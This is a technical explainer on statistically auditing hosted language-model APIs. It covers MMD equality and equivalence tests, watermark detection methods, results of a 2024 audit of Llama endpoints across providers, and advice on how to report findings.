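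If a model would normally choose between tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, but the watermark makes it always return the same one, that position adds 1 − Σpᵢ² to the squared Hamming MMD, averaged over keys. In the four-word example this is 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the green-list watermark. In the artificial example with 50 tokens and two equally likely options for each, the squared MMD is 25, while the noise for one prompt with ten completions is about 1. A watermark that can't be detected from one completion can therefore be easier to detect from ten completions than a green-list watermark is.

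Kuditipudi's scheme is harder to detect because it can start at many places in its list of numbers. With a list of 256 numbers, a prompt has at most 256 different completions under the same settings, and the squared MMD in the artificial example falls from 25 to about 25/256 ≈ 0.1. Resampling from a pool of 250 completions, which an earlier section described as a source of false positives, has almost the same effect. With 25 prompts, the predicted power is about 0.13 at ten completions per prompt and 0.8 at 50. With a list of 2,048 numbers, it would take about 400 completions per prompt to reach a power of 0.8.

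These are calculations for an artificial model, since Gao and colleagues tested only a green-list watermark.

### What has been proved and tested

Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that several distortion-free schemes preserve the distribution of a single completion if they never reuse random numbers within it. They also prove that no watermark the key holder can detect preserves the joint distribution of many completions that share a key.

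The 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues gives a simple proof that repeating a prompt can reveal a watermark. If every key left the distribution of completions unchanged, even the key holder would have nothing to detect. At least some keys must therefore change it, and with enough completions under one of those keys, the change can be detected with any desired level of confidence. The proof doesn't establish how many completions are enough.

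They also measured the difference, first by generating one summary for each of 1,000 prompts. They then generated 1,000 completions for each of ten prompts under a fixed key. For each of the ten, they compared the mean perplexity of the watermarked and original models, and averaged the absolute differences.

| Watermark | Perplexity, one completion per prompt | Perplexity difference, 1,000 per prompt |
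|---|---|---|
| None | 6.39 | 0.18 |
| Green list, bias 2 | 8.37 | 1.94 |
| SynthID-Text | 6.37 | 0.83 |
| Kuditipudi, Gumbel version | 6.19 | 2.00 |
| Kuditipudi, second version | 6.58 | 1.49 |

The 0.18 in the first row is the difference between two runs of the unwatermarked model. With one completion per prompt, the distortion-free schemes barely change perplexity. With repeated prompts, the differences are several times larger than would be expected by chance, and one is larger than the green-list watermark's. Ten prompts is a small sample, and perplexity is only one feature of the text. Some other distortion-free schemes in the same experiment showed no unusual difference in perplexity, though their translation scores did shift.

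### Changing keys, caches and undetectable schemes

A provider could use a new key for every request. With a distortion-free scheme, the completions would then be independent draws from the original distribution, and no test could distinguish them from the trusted copy's.

The drawback of using many keys is that the key holder must check a text against every one. If one check has a false positive rate of p, checking M keys has a rate of 1 − (1 − p)^M, as the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues shows. With 1,000 keys and a rate of 0.001 for each, the key holder would flag 63 per cent of unwatermarked texts. A stricter threshold would lower this rate but miss more watermarked texts.

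Using a small pool of keys makes a watermark harder to detect, but not impossible. If the software picks one of K keys at random for each request, and the shifts the keys cause in the output distribution are independent and average to zero, the squared MMD falls to about 1/K of its value for one key. The auditor then needs about K times as many completions per prompt.

Providers can also change keys on a schedule. If a provider uses a new key every hour and the auditor spreads ten completions of each prompt over a day, most will have different keys. To look for a watermark, the auditor should send all the requests for one prompt close together. This requires a separate run from the one recommended in earlier sections, which spreads requests out to catch changes in traffic.

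Some schemes keep a cache of recent contexts and switch the watermark off when a context recurs. If the auditor sends the same prompt ten times in a row, only the first completion may have a watermarked first token. The squared MMD at that position is then 1 per cent of its full value, by the rule for mixed traffic.

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed a stronger kind of scheme. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes their standard of undetectability, under which no test without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original in feasible (polynomial) time, even after many requests chosen in response to earlier answers. The MMD test runs in polynomial time, so the guarantee applies to it.

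In one watermarking scheme, the software samples normally until the completion contains enough randomness, then uses that opening as part of the seed for the watermark. Ten completions of a prompt will have different openings and therefore different seeds. A short completion may end before the watermark begins.

This does not contradict the proof that a fixed key must change the distribution. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes between statistical undetectability, where the two distributions are identical, and computational undetectability, where finding the difference is infeasible. Christ, Gunn and Zamir guarantee only the second, and only if their cryptography is secure. In either case, an auditor without the key cannot feasibly detect the watermark. *Watermark Forensics* also models Kuditipudi's scheme and SynthID-Text as undetectable without the key, but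 that assumption fails when an auditor can repeat prompts under one key.

Undetectable schemes have much less experimental support. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) considered the Christ scheme impractical, mainly because it generates text slowly. They tested a simpler version, which applies Aaronson's watermark only when the preceding tokens are unpredictable enough. As they raised this threshold, the watermark became harder to find without the key, but also weaker for the key holder. Secrecy increased faster than strength declined, so a provider could gain some secrecy with a moderate loss of strength.

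### Tests built for watermarks

When an equality test rejects, the cause may or may not be a watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues designed three tests for specific kinds of watermark. These tests need no trusted copy of the model, so they also work on closed models. The costs below are based on OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

| Watermark | What the test looks for | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
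| Green list | Word choices that depend on the tokens just before them | 8,100 | $2.43 |
| Fixed key list | Too few different completions | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| With a cache | Different choices before and after a context enters the cache | 150 | $0.10 |

For the green-list test, the auditor asks the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list. The sentence begins with a phrase such as "I bought" and ends with a repeated digit. The green list depends on the digit but not on the verb. If the model chooses a particular fruit more often after one digit, whatever the verb, this suggests a watermark. The auditor uses a permutation test to calculate a p-value for this pattern.

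Gloaguen and colleagues ran this test on seven open models, each with eight versions of the green-list watermark. The median p-value was below 0.05 in 54 of the 56 combinations, and both exceptions were on Qwen2 7B. The test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, once the number of repeated digits matched the watermark's context length. It still worked when the software chose among three keys at random.

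To detect a watermark that uses a fixed key list, the auditor sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the different completions. A model without a watermark should return 1,000 different completions. The expected count is about 251 with a list of 256 numbers and about 791 with a list of 2,048. The test detected the watermark at both list lengths in every run on all seven models.

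The cache test prompts the model to choose between two fruits, first with a context already in the cache and then with the cache cleared. At a significance level of 0.05, its detection rate ranged from 56 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and watermarking scheme.

The green-list and fixed-list tests also work when a provider applies the watermark to only some requests. With the watermark switched off for every second request, their median p-values stayed at 0.001 or below. The MMD test would need about four times as many completions per prompt to make up for the same dilution.

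*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Water-Probe, a single test for many watermarking schemes. In its first version, the auditor asks the model to write a fixed string such as "abcd" and then name a country with a large population. The string determines the random numbers that the watermark uses for the answer. The auditor records how the distribution of answers changes between two strings, then repeats the experiment with a similar question. The two changes should be similar if the model is watermarked and unrelated if it isn't.

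This doesn't work for a fixed key list, because the starting place doesn't depend on the string. In the second version, the model first writes a few random words. Completions that begin with the same words usually have the same starting place, so the auditor can group them.

The table shows the similarity score averaged over nine models, with 10,000 samples each.

| Watermark | First version | Second version |
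|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Green list | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Aaronson's Gumbel scheme | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Kuditipudi, Gumbel version | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Kuditipudi, second version | 0.03 | 0.73 |

Aaronson's distortion-free scheme was the easiest to detect, as the calculation for repeated completions would suggest. The first version gave stable results with 1,000 samples, while the second needed at least 10,000. Liu and colleagues estimated random variation from only three repeats per experiment, so their scores are more informative than their confidence levels.

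They also propose a defence called Water-Bag, which picks at random between keys and their inverses. A key and its inverse shift the probabilities in opposite directions, so their average is the original distribution. With one key and its inverse, the first version's score for a green-list watermark fell from 0.42 to 0.05. The second version still scored 0.34, but this fell to 0.16 with a bag of eight keys. Water-Bag would also remove the MMD signal at the first token, though a weaker one could remain at later positions. The watermark also became less robust. After another model rewrote the text, the key holder's F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, was 0.70 with eight keys and 0.84 with one.

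Water-Probe also cannot find a watermark that uses the same green list at every step, because there is no second list to compare. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with those expected from an unwatermarked model, but they acknowledge that an ordinary quirk of the model could look like a watermark. An equality test has the advantage here because the trusted copy has the same quirks.

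An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can start with an equality test, which uses ordinary prompts and a few hundred requests. If that test rejects equality, the specialised tests can check for known types of watermark, though they may miss a new design.

### Which providers disclose a watermark

In 2024, Google DeepMind announced that it had added SynthID-Text to Gemini's website and app. Gloaguen and colleagues describe this as the first real deployment of a text watermark. They found no sign of it in the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is consistent with what Google DeepMind had said. Their three original tests also found no watermark in the APIs for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with p-values between 0.135 and 0.998.

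Those results predate the watermarks Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026. Besides its EU plan, OpenAI lets API customers opt in to watermarking. The same company may therefore watermark text in one product or region but not another, so an auditor has to test the service they use.

Companies that host open-weight models have disclosed less. None of the nine that Gao and colleagues audited in 2024 disclosed a watermark.

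## What a rejection or a pass says about the model

A rejection is evidence that the endpoint's completions differ from the reference on the chosen prompts, and a pass means the test found no such difference. Neither result alone settles what most customers want to know, such as whether the provider quantised the model or whether its answers have become worse.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

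In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues sampled 31 endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models. The researchers tested the 8B models on Wikipedia, HumanEval and UltraChat prompts, and the 70B models on Wikipedia alone, with an average of ten completions per prompt. An endpoint failed if at least half of its repeated tests rejected both the fp32 and the fp16 reference.

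Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. The table gives the share of tests that rejected each endpoint, after correction for several prompt sets. The last five rows are controls, for which the researchers ran the same procedure on their local copies.

| Source | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
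| Groq | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Fireworks | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Replicate | 0.02 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Azure | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Together | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Deepinfra | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Anyscale | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| Local fp32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Local fp16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Local int8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Local nf4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
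| Local watermark | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The company Perplexity failed every test on every prompt set. All four of Amazon's endpoints, two of Groq's and one of Fireworks' also failed.

Amazon's Llama-3 70B is the most doubtful of the eleven. Its rate is 0.58 here, but Gao and colleagues also report 0.32 for what should be the same test, since the 70B models had only one prompt set and needed no correction. The two rates for the watermarked copy of that model differ even more, at 0.50 and 0.07. In one of their summaries, Amazon's endpoint fails and Replicate's passes, while in another the results are reversed. They don't explain the mismatch, so it is safer to treat both endpoints as borderline.

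Only two companies disclosed a change. Fireworks mentioned semantic caching, and Together mentioned quantisation. Together still passed every test, although the researchers sampled its Llama-3.1 models from "Turbo" endpoints, the only ones it offered at the time. An endpoint can therefore pass even when its provider says it uses quantisation.

Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded Together. He declared this tie and did the work in his Stanford role. The researchers say they shared nothing about the project with Together or any other audited provider before publication. They also released the completions, so anyone can recompute the result for Together.

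These results describe services from the summer of 2024, and what the same companies sell may have changed since. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while the researchers were still collecting data. Anyone choosing a provider now would need to find a more recent audit or run a new one.

Several later studies have found differences between services that use the same model name, though none repeats the 2024 design. *Real Money, Fake Models* compared three shadow APIs with the official ones and found widespread inconsistencies. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which resell access to many models. It checked their documentation, pricing pages and policies and found no explicit disclosure of the practices it discusses. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined hosted versions of open-weight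 models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. It concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify the service a customer receives.

### Why a rejection does not identify the cause

Changes other than quantisation and watermarking can also make an endpoint fail the test. Gao and colleagues compared samples drawn at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5 with a reference drawn at 1. Across three models, the test's power was 1.00 in every case except one model at 1.5, where it was 0.97. A provider that ignores the requested temperature is therefore much easier to detect than one that serves an int8 copy of a small model.

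Light fine-tuning also triggers the test. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. It detected the change on Wikipedia prompts even though one of the two training sets was code. A provider that fine-tuned a model for one narrow purpose could therefore fail an audit on an unrelated task.

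The test usually detects when a model has been replaced altogether. With each of five Llama and Mistral models as the reference, it detected a switch to a model from another family every time. Switches within the Llama family were harder to detect. If a provider sold Llama-3.1 70B and served Llama-3.1 8B, the power was only 0.53. The power was 0.99 for the researchers' int8 copy of the 70B model, although that is a far less serious substitution.

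The developer's own settings can also cause a rejection. *API-TAIL* found that the developer of one model in the study applied a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint. A presence penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the answer. When the study left such penalties out of the settings it counted as legitimate, its test flagged the developer's endpoint in 27 per cent of audits. The test also flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent of those with longer ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* also reports that configuration changes caused rejections when the model was the same. Mistakes by the auditor, such as a wrong chat template or a missing space, may also cause rejections.

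A rejection can also be a false positive, and the p-value is not the probability that it is one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints are altered, and a test at a level of 0.01 detects 90 per cent of them. It flags 45 altered endpoints and nine or ten of the 950 faithful ones, so about one rejection in six is false. At a level of 0.05, it flags about 48 faithful endpoints, and about half of the rejections are false. The auditor should repeat the test with new completions before accusing a provider.

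### Looking for clues in the three averages

The squared MMD combines three average similarities: between two completions from the trusted copy, between two from the endpoint, and between one from each. An auditor can learn something about the kind of change by looking at these averages separately.

The next table illustrates this with the earlier example of the four words that can follow "So long and thanks for". It gives the probability that two draws match if the endpoint uses a temperature of 0.5, or if it adds the green-list watermark that favours "the" and "your".

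| Endpoint | Two from the copy | Two from the endpoint | One from each | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.454 | 0.377 | 0.03 |
| Watermark | 0.331 | 0.486 | 0.283 | 0.25 |

In both cases, the endpoint's completions resemble each other more than the copy's do, but the "one from each" column differs. A lower temperature makes the copy's most likely words even more likely, so the endpoint's completions match the copy's more often than the copy's match each other. The watermark favours words at random and could have favoured "all" instead, so over many prompts it should not raise the average match between the endpoint's completions and the copy's.

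Gao and colleagues noticed that Perplexity's completions varied unusually little. For a prompt about a book of interviews by Tom Weaver, they print three completions from Perplexity's endpoint and three from the reference. Perplexity's completions all gave the same publisher and year, while two of the reference completions gave different answers and the third gave neither a publisher nor a year. Gao and colleagues suggest that Perplexity was caching answers or had implemented the temperature setting incorrectly.

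On HumanEval, Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B had an accuracy of 0.06, compared with 0.67 for the fp32 reference. Making a model choose its most likely tokens more often would be unlikely to lower its accuracy this much, so the endpoint probably differed in some other way as well.

### Comparing the endpoint with altered copies

The auditor can investigate further by making local copies with known changes, such as int8 weights, a watermark or a lower temperature, and measuring the endpoint's distance from each. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between all the endpoints and the quantised copies they had made. They then grouped the endpoints and copies using spectral clustering, which puts items close to each other in the same group. The endpoints that had passed the audit were typically in the same group as the fp32 and fp16 copies.

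A more direct approach is to repeat the equality test using an altered copy of the model as the reference, such as one quantised to int8. If an endpoint fails against the published weights but passes against the int8 copy, int8 quantisation is a plausible explanation. If it fails against both, the quantisation used in that copy does not fully explain the difference.

Even then, passing against the int8 copy doesn't prove that the endpoint serves an int8 model. The test may have too little power to tell the two apart, or a different change may produce similar text. A provider may also have made several changes at once. An int8 model served at a temperature of 0.7, for example, could fail against every copy that has only one of those changes.

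One of the copies will also always be the closest match, even when the true cause is not among them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* reports that its method identifies models accurately, but the evidence comes from simulations built on stored samples of known models. A real endpoint might serve a model, or a quantised version of one, that the auditor has never sampled.

The comparison is therefore most useful for ruling out explanations. If a provider says the difference comes from fp8 weights, for example, the auditor can make an fp8 copy and test the provider's model against it. A rejection would cast doubt on the provider's explanation, although the provider's fp8 method might differ from the auditor's. The auditor could then ask which software the provider used and repeat the test with that.

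### How large the difference is

A very small p-value can come from a large difference or a large sample, so the auditor should report the estimated squared MMD to describe the size of the difference.

Gao and colleagues estimated the squared MMD with an average of 100 completions per prompt. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had a squared MMD of 0.03 from the fp32 reference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was also at 0.03, and the open models Phi-3 Mini and OLMo 7B were at 0.04. The researchers write that some endpoints were further from the reference than an entirely different model. This example supports the slightly weaker claim that Perplexity's endpoint was about as far away as a different model.

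Their definition scales the kernel so that each completion's similarity to itself is 1. On that scale, a squared MMD of 0.03 means that the share of positions with matching characters is about 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, for two completions from the same source than for one from each source. This difference seems small because two long texts rarely have the same character in the same position, even when the same model wrote both.

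Resampling from the small pools of API completions also inflates the estimate, by at most 1/250 = 0.004 on this scale. That makes little difference to a value of 0.03, but it could matter for an endpoint that is only 0.005 from the reference.

The matching distances don't show that Perplexity was serving GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both have an unsquared MMD of about 0.17 from the reference, but they could differ from it in opposite ways. By the triangle inequality, the MMD between them could be anything from 0 to about 0.35. The auditor would have to measure that distance separately.

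A small distance doesn't prove that the model is the right one either. Gao and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes produce similar text, so the test had trouble distinguishing the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1. They suggest that a model's training data affects the distance more than its size does.

### Whether the answers are worse

The MMD measures how much the text has changed, but not whether it has become better or worse. A program can mark the answers to HumanEval, so the table compares the accuracy of each version of Llama-3.1 8B with the share of equality tests that rejected it on the same prompts.

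| Version of Llama-3.1 8B | HumanEval accuracy | Rejection rate on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Fireworks | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Local fp32 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Together | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Deepinfra | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Local watermark | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Local int8 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Local fp16 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Groq | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Local nf4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

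Fireworks and Perplexity both failed the test every time, but one was as accurate as the reference and the other got nearly everything wrong. So a rejection alone isn't evidence that the answers are worse.

The size of the MMD is more informative than whether the test rejects or passes the model. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of versions and found that a larger MMD tended to come with a larger gap in accuracy. The R² was 0.392, so a straight line based on the MMD accounts for about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap. Each version appears in many pairs, so the pairs provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

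A positive MMD does not show which version is better, because some endpoints with a positive MMD were more accurate than the local model and others were less accurate. When both versions are bad, their text can also differ greatly even if their accuracy is similar. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B and the nf4 copy had nearly the same accuracy, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote strings of exclamation marks.

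Gao and colleagues recommend treating a large MMD as a reason to examine the answers by hand. This is most useful for tasks such as summarising or dialogue, where no program can mark the answers. A customer who has a good automatic measure of quality should use it alongside the equality test, since a model's wording can change without the model becoming less useful.

### What a pass rules out

The control rows show which changes the audit could have missed. On the Wikipedia prompts, the test rejected the int8 copy of Llama-3.1 8B at a rate of 0.00, the same rate as for the fp32 copy, so a pass on these prompts was no evidence against int8 quantisation.

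Adding the other two prompt sets helped only slightly. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a provider serves Llama-3.1 8B in int8, and an 80 per cent chance that it serves fp16. With all three prompt sets, the test rejects the int8 copy 12 per cent of the time and never rejects the fp16 copy, so a pass lowers the probability of int8 only from 20 to 18 per cent. For Llama-3.1 70B, the test rejects the int8 copy 92 per cent of the time, so a pass lowers the probability to 2 per cent.

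The same audit can give strong evidence about one change and almost none about another. For Llama-3.1 70B, a pass was good evidence that the model was not the researchers' int8 copy, but very weak evidence against a watermark, which the test detected only 6 per cent of the time. An auditor who reports a pass should therefore list the changes the test could detect.

The three providers that passed the test for Llama-3.1 8B may not have matched the reference exactly. On HumanEval, the test rejected Azure at a rate of 0.29, Together at 0.27 and Deepinfra at 0.19. These rates are below the threshold of 0.5 but above the fp32 copy's rate of 0.10, and even that rate was too high. The endpoints may have differed slightly from both references, or the small pools of API completions may have raised the rates.

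Later tests have similar gaps. *API-TAIL* was designed to detect when a different model answers some of the requests, and it seldom flags 4-bit weights when the answers are short. Across eight endpoints that advertised 4-bit formats, it flagged at most 1.3 per cent of audits with answers of up to 30 tokens. With answers of up to 400 tokens, it never flagged the three Qwen endpoints but flagged the five Gemma endpoints in 2 to 53 per cent of audits.

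A pass also covers only the prompts, dates and traffic that the auditor sampled. It can miss a change that affects a small share of requests, and it is not evidence about other regions, products or later dates. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider might also treat audit queries differently if it can recognise them.

### Showing that a difference is small

To show that an endpoint is close to the reference, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference differ by at least a stated tolerance, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller. Collecting too few completions makes either test less likely to reject, which benefits the provider in an ordinary test but makes it harder to clear the provider in an equivalence test.

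The standard method is called two one-sided tests. Singh explains it for a compressed model and its original on the same benchmark questions. Let Δ be the difference in accuracy and m the tolerance. The null hypothesis of one test is that Δ is −m or lower, and that of the other is that Δ is m or higher. If the auditor rejects both at the 0.05 level, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than m in either direction. This is the same as checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and m.

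If the two models really are equally accurate, an 80 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion takes about

n = 8.56 × d / m²

questions, where d is the share of questions that only one of the models answers correctly. Singh uses 6.18 instead of 8.56. With that number, each one-sided test has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting, but the chance that both reject is only about 60 per cent. On MMLU, the median value of d in the comparisons that Singh collected was 0.14. A tolerance of two percentage points therefore takes about 3,000 questions, and a tolerance of one point takes about 12,000.

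If d were 0.12, the median across all of Singh's benchmarks, the smallest tolerance that HumanEval's 164 problems could support would be about 7.9 points. In an API audit, d would probably be higher, because at a temperature of 1 even two runs of the same model often get different problems right.

Published claims about quantised models seldom meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a numerical tolerance set in advance. Most of the public comparisons in Singh's larger collection were inconclusive because they showed no significant difference but had too few questions to establish equivalence within two points.

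### An equivalence test for the text itself

Two models can be equally accurate and still produce different text. To show that the completions themselves are similar, the auditor can set a tolerance θ for the unsquared MMD. Because a distance cannot be negative, the auditor needs only one of the two one-sided tests. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes two versions of this test.

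The first version assumes that the estimated squared MMD roughly follows a normal distribution. At a level of 0.05, it declares equivalence if the estimate is at least 1.64 standard errors below θ². In Liu and Gandy's experiments, it did so too often when the true distance equalled the tolerance, especially when the tolerance was small. The normal approximation becomes less accurate as the two distributions get closer, which is the case that matters to an auditor.

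The second version relies on the triangle inequality: the true MMD is at most the estimated MMD plus the sampling error from each set of completions. The auditor estimates the combined error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the collected completions with replacement. The auditor declares equivalence if the estimated MMD plus the 95th percentile of that error is below θ. This version controlled the false positive rate well in the experiments but had less power than the first.

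Showing that an endpoint is close to the reference takes far more data than detecting a difference of the same size. The artificial example with 50 tokens and two equally likely options for each gives a rough estimate. With 25 prompts, the ordinary test needs about five completions per prompt to detect a squared MMD of 1 with a power of 0.8. The second version would need about 400 per prompt to show that the squared MMD is below 1. Those 10,000 requests would have cost about $5.60 at the 2024 price of Azure's Llama-3 70B, which an auditor can afford for short completions.

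The meaning of the result depends on the kernel. Liu and Gandy assume a kernel that detects the differences the Hamming kernel misses. With the Hamming kernel, the model that answers "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" would still count as equivalent to the original.

Liu and Gandy also propose setting θ to the smallest tolerance that the test can support with a given power. The tolerance then depends on the sample size, so an auditor with little data would accept large differences. It would be better to base the tolerance on changes that matter to the customer. The auditor could measure the distance between two unmodified copies on different GPUs and the distance between the trusted copy and an int8 copy, then choose a value between them. Showing that the endpoint is within that tolerance would rule out the int8 copy.

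If the auditor is worried about only one change, they can use a method that needs fewer completions, roughly as many as an ordinary test. They can simulate the whole audit many times with the int8 copy in place of the endpoint and record the squared MMD each time. If the real endpoint's value is lower than 95 per cent of the simulated ones, they can reject the hypothesis that it serves that int8 copy, at a level of 0.05. This rules out only the copy that the auditor made.

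### How to report each result

Singh recommends that anyone who claims two models are equivalent state a tolerance, run the paired test, report how many individual answers changed, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the answers. Most of this also applies to an API audit. The auditor should also publish the dates, prompts, decoding settings and reference, and how often the procedure rejected the trusted copy. If the completions are released too, others can check the result or try a different kernel.

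A report of a rejection should describe the difference and leave the cause open:

> On 3 and 4 November, completions from this endpoint differed from those of the published fp16 weights on 50 coding prompts at temperature 1 (p = 0.002). A second sample gave the same result. The test does not show what caused the difference or whether the answers are worse.

An auditor who has compared the endpoint with altered copies can make a slightly stronger claim. *Real Money, Fake Models* sets a good example by describing its evidence as "consistent with" deceptive claims in some endpoints. Words such as "fake" or "dishonest" describe the provider's intentions, and the completions contain no direct evidence of intent.

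> The endpoint's completions differed from those of the published weights, but a test against a local int8 copy found no difference. This is consistent with 8-bit quantisation, though other changes could produce the same result.

For a pass, the auditor should give the power against each change they simulated. The figures here are the ones for Llama-3.1 70B in the 2024 audit:

> The test found no difference from the published weights on these prompts and dates. In simulations, the same procedure detected an int8 copy 92 per cent of the time and a watermarked copy 6 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence against int8 quantisation of this kind and almost no evidence about watermarking.

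If the auditor has not measured the power, the only defensible conclusion is that the result is inconclusive. "Verified" and "full precision" would both be wrong. A stronger statement requires an equivalence test with a tolerance that the auditor chose before looking at the endpoint's completions:

At a significance level of 0.05, the squared Hamming MMD between the endpoint and the published weights was below 0.5 on these prompts. A local int8 copy had a squared MMD of 0.8 from the published weights. During the two-day audit, the endpoint's wording was therefore closer to the published model's than the int8 copy's was.

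## When another test serves better

The MMD test needs only text from the endpoint and samples from a reference. Some auditors can also run the published weights, get log probabilities from the API, or get help from the provider. Other tests can use this extra information to find smaller changes, or the same changes at lower cost.

The choice also depends on whether the auditor wants to compare an endpoint with the published weights or with its own earlier behaviour, because some tests work well only for the second comparison.

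### Scoring the endpoint's text with the trusted copy

An auditor who runs the published weights can compute P(y | x) for any completion that the endpoint returns. A goodness-of-fit test uses these probabilities to compare how often each completion appeared with how often it should have appeared. For N completions from the endpoint, the simplest version adds up

|count of (x, y) − N π(x) P(y | x)|

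over all possible prompts and completions. That sum has far too many terms to compute, so Gao and colleagues kept only the completions that the endpoint had actually returned.

Gao and colleagues tried several of these approximate tests on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. The two best were a version that squares the differences and a form of chi-squared test. Both beat their two-sample counterparts when N was below 1,000, which includes the usual budget of 250, but did worse with larger samples. In theory, knowing the probabilities should only help, so they suspect that the approximation introduces a bias. One weakness of the simplest version is that its total is close to N whichever model wrote the text. This is because a 50-token completion usually has a tiny probability and appears once, which makes nearly every term almost exactly 1.

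Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test uses the trusted copy differently. The auditor sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and draws 100 completions of it from the trusted copy. The auditor then gives every completion a log-rank score, which is the average of the logarithms of its tokens' ranks. A token's rank is its place when the trusted copy sorts the vocabulary by probability, so after "So long and thanks for", "all" has rank 1, "the" 2, "your" 3 and "that" 4. A completion made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.

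Next, the auditor ranks the endpoint's completion by score among the 100 from the trusted copy. If it scores higher than 62 of them, with no ties, its position r is 0.62. A random number breaks any ties. If both sides serve the same model, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An endpoint that picks unlikely tokens too often produces positions close to 1, and one with too low a temperature produces positions close to 0.

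The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread. With n prompts and the positions sorted from lowest to highest, the statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

For four prompts, positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a test statistic of 0.02, while positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. At a significance level of 0.05, the test rejects when the statistic is above roughly 0.46.

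Zhu and colleagues compared the rank-based test with the Hamming MMD test, allowing each 100 API calls. The rank-based test used 100 prompts once each, and the MMD test used ten prompts ten times each. They sampled completions of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. They varied the share of requests sent to a quantised model from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged each test's power over all shares. Rejecting at random would give an average power of 0.05.

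| Quantised model | Conversation: rank / MMD | Code: rank / MMD | Mathematics: rank / MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 / 0.21 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.22 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.18 |
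| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.06 |

The rank-based test did better than the MMD test in eight of the nine comparisons with 4-bit models, sometimes by a wide margin. Neither test was useful for detecting 8-bit Gemma or Mistral. The MMD test did slightly better on 8-bit Llama for conversation and code.

The comparison somewhat favours the rank-based test, which had 100 completions per prompt from the trusted copy, while the MMD test had ten. More of these completions would have helped the MMD test, though probably only a little.

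Sending each prompt once also prevents a provider from spotting the audit by looking for repeated prompts. It helps, too, when the provider uses a substitute model for only some requests. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts the test needs is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the distribution of positions and an even spread. If the provider uses the substitute for a share e of requests, that squared distance is multiplied by e², so the auditor needs 1/e² times as many prompts. The MMD test needs the same increase, but in repeated completions of the same prompts.

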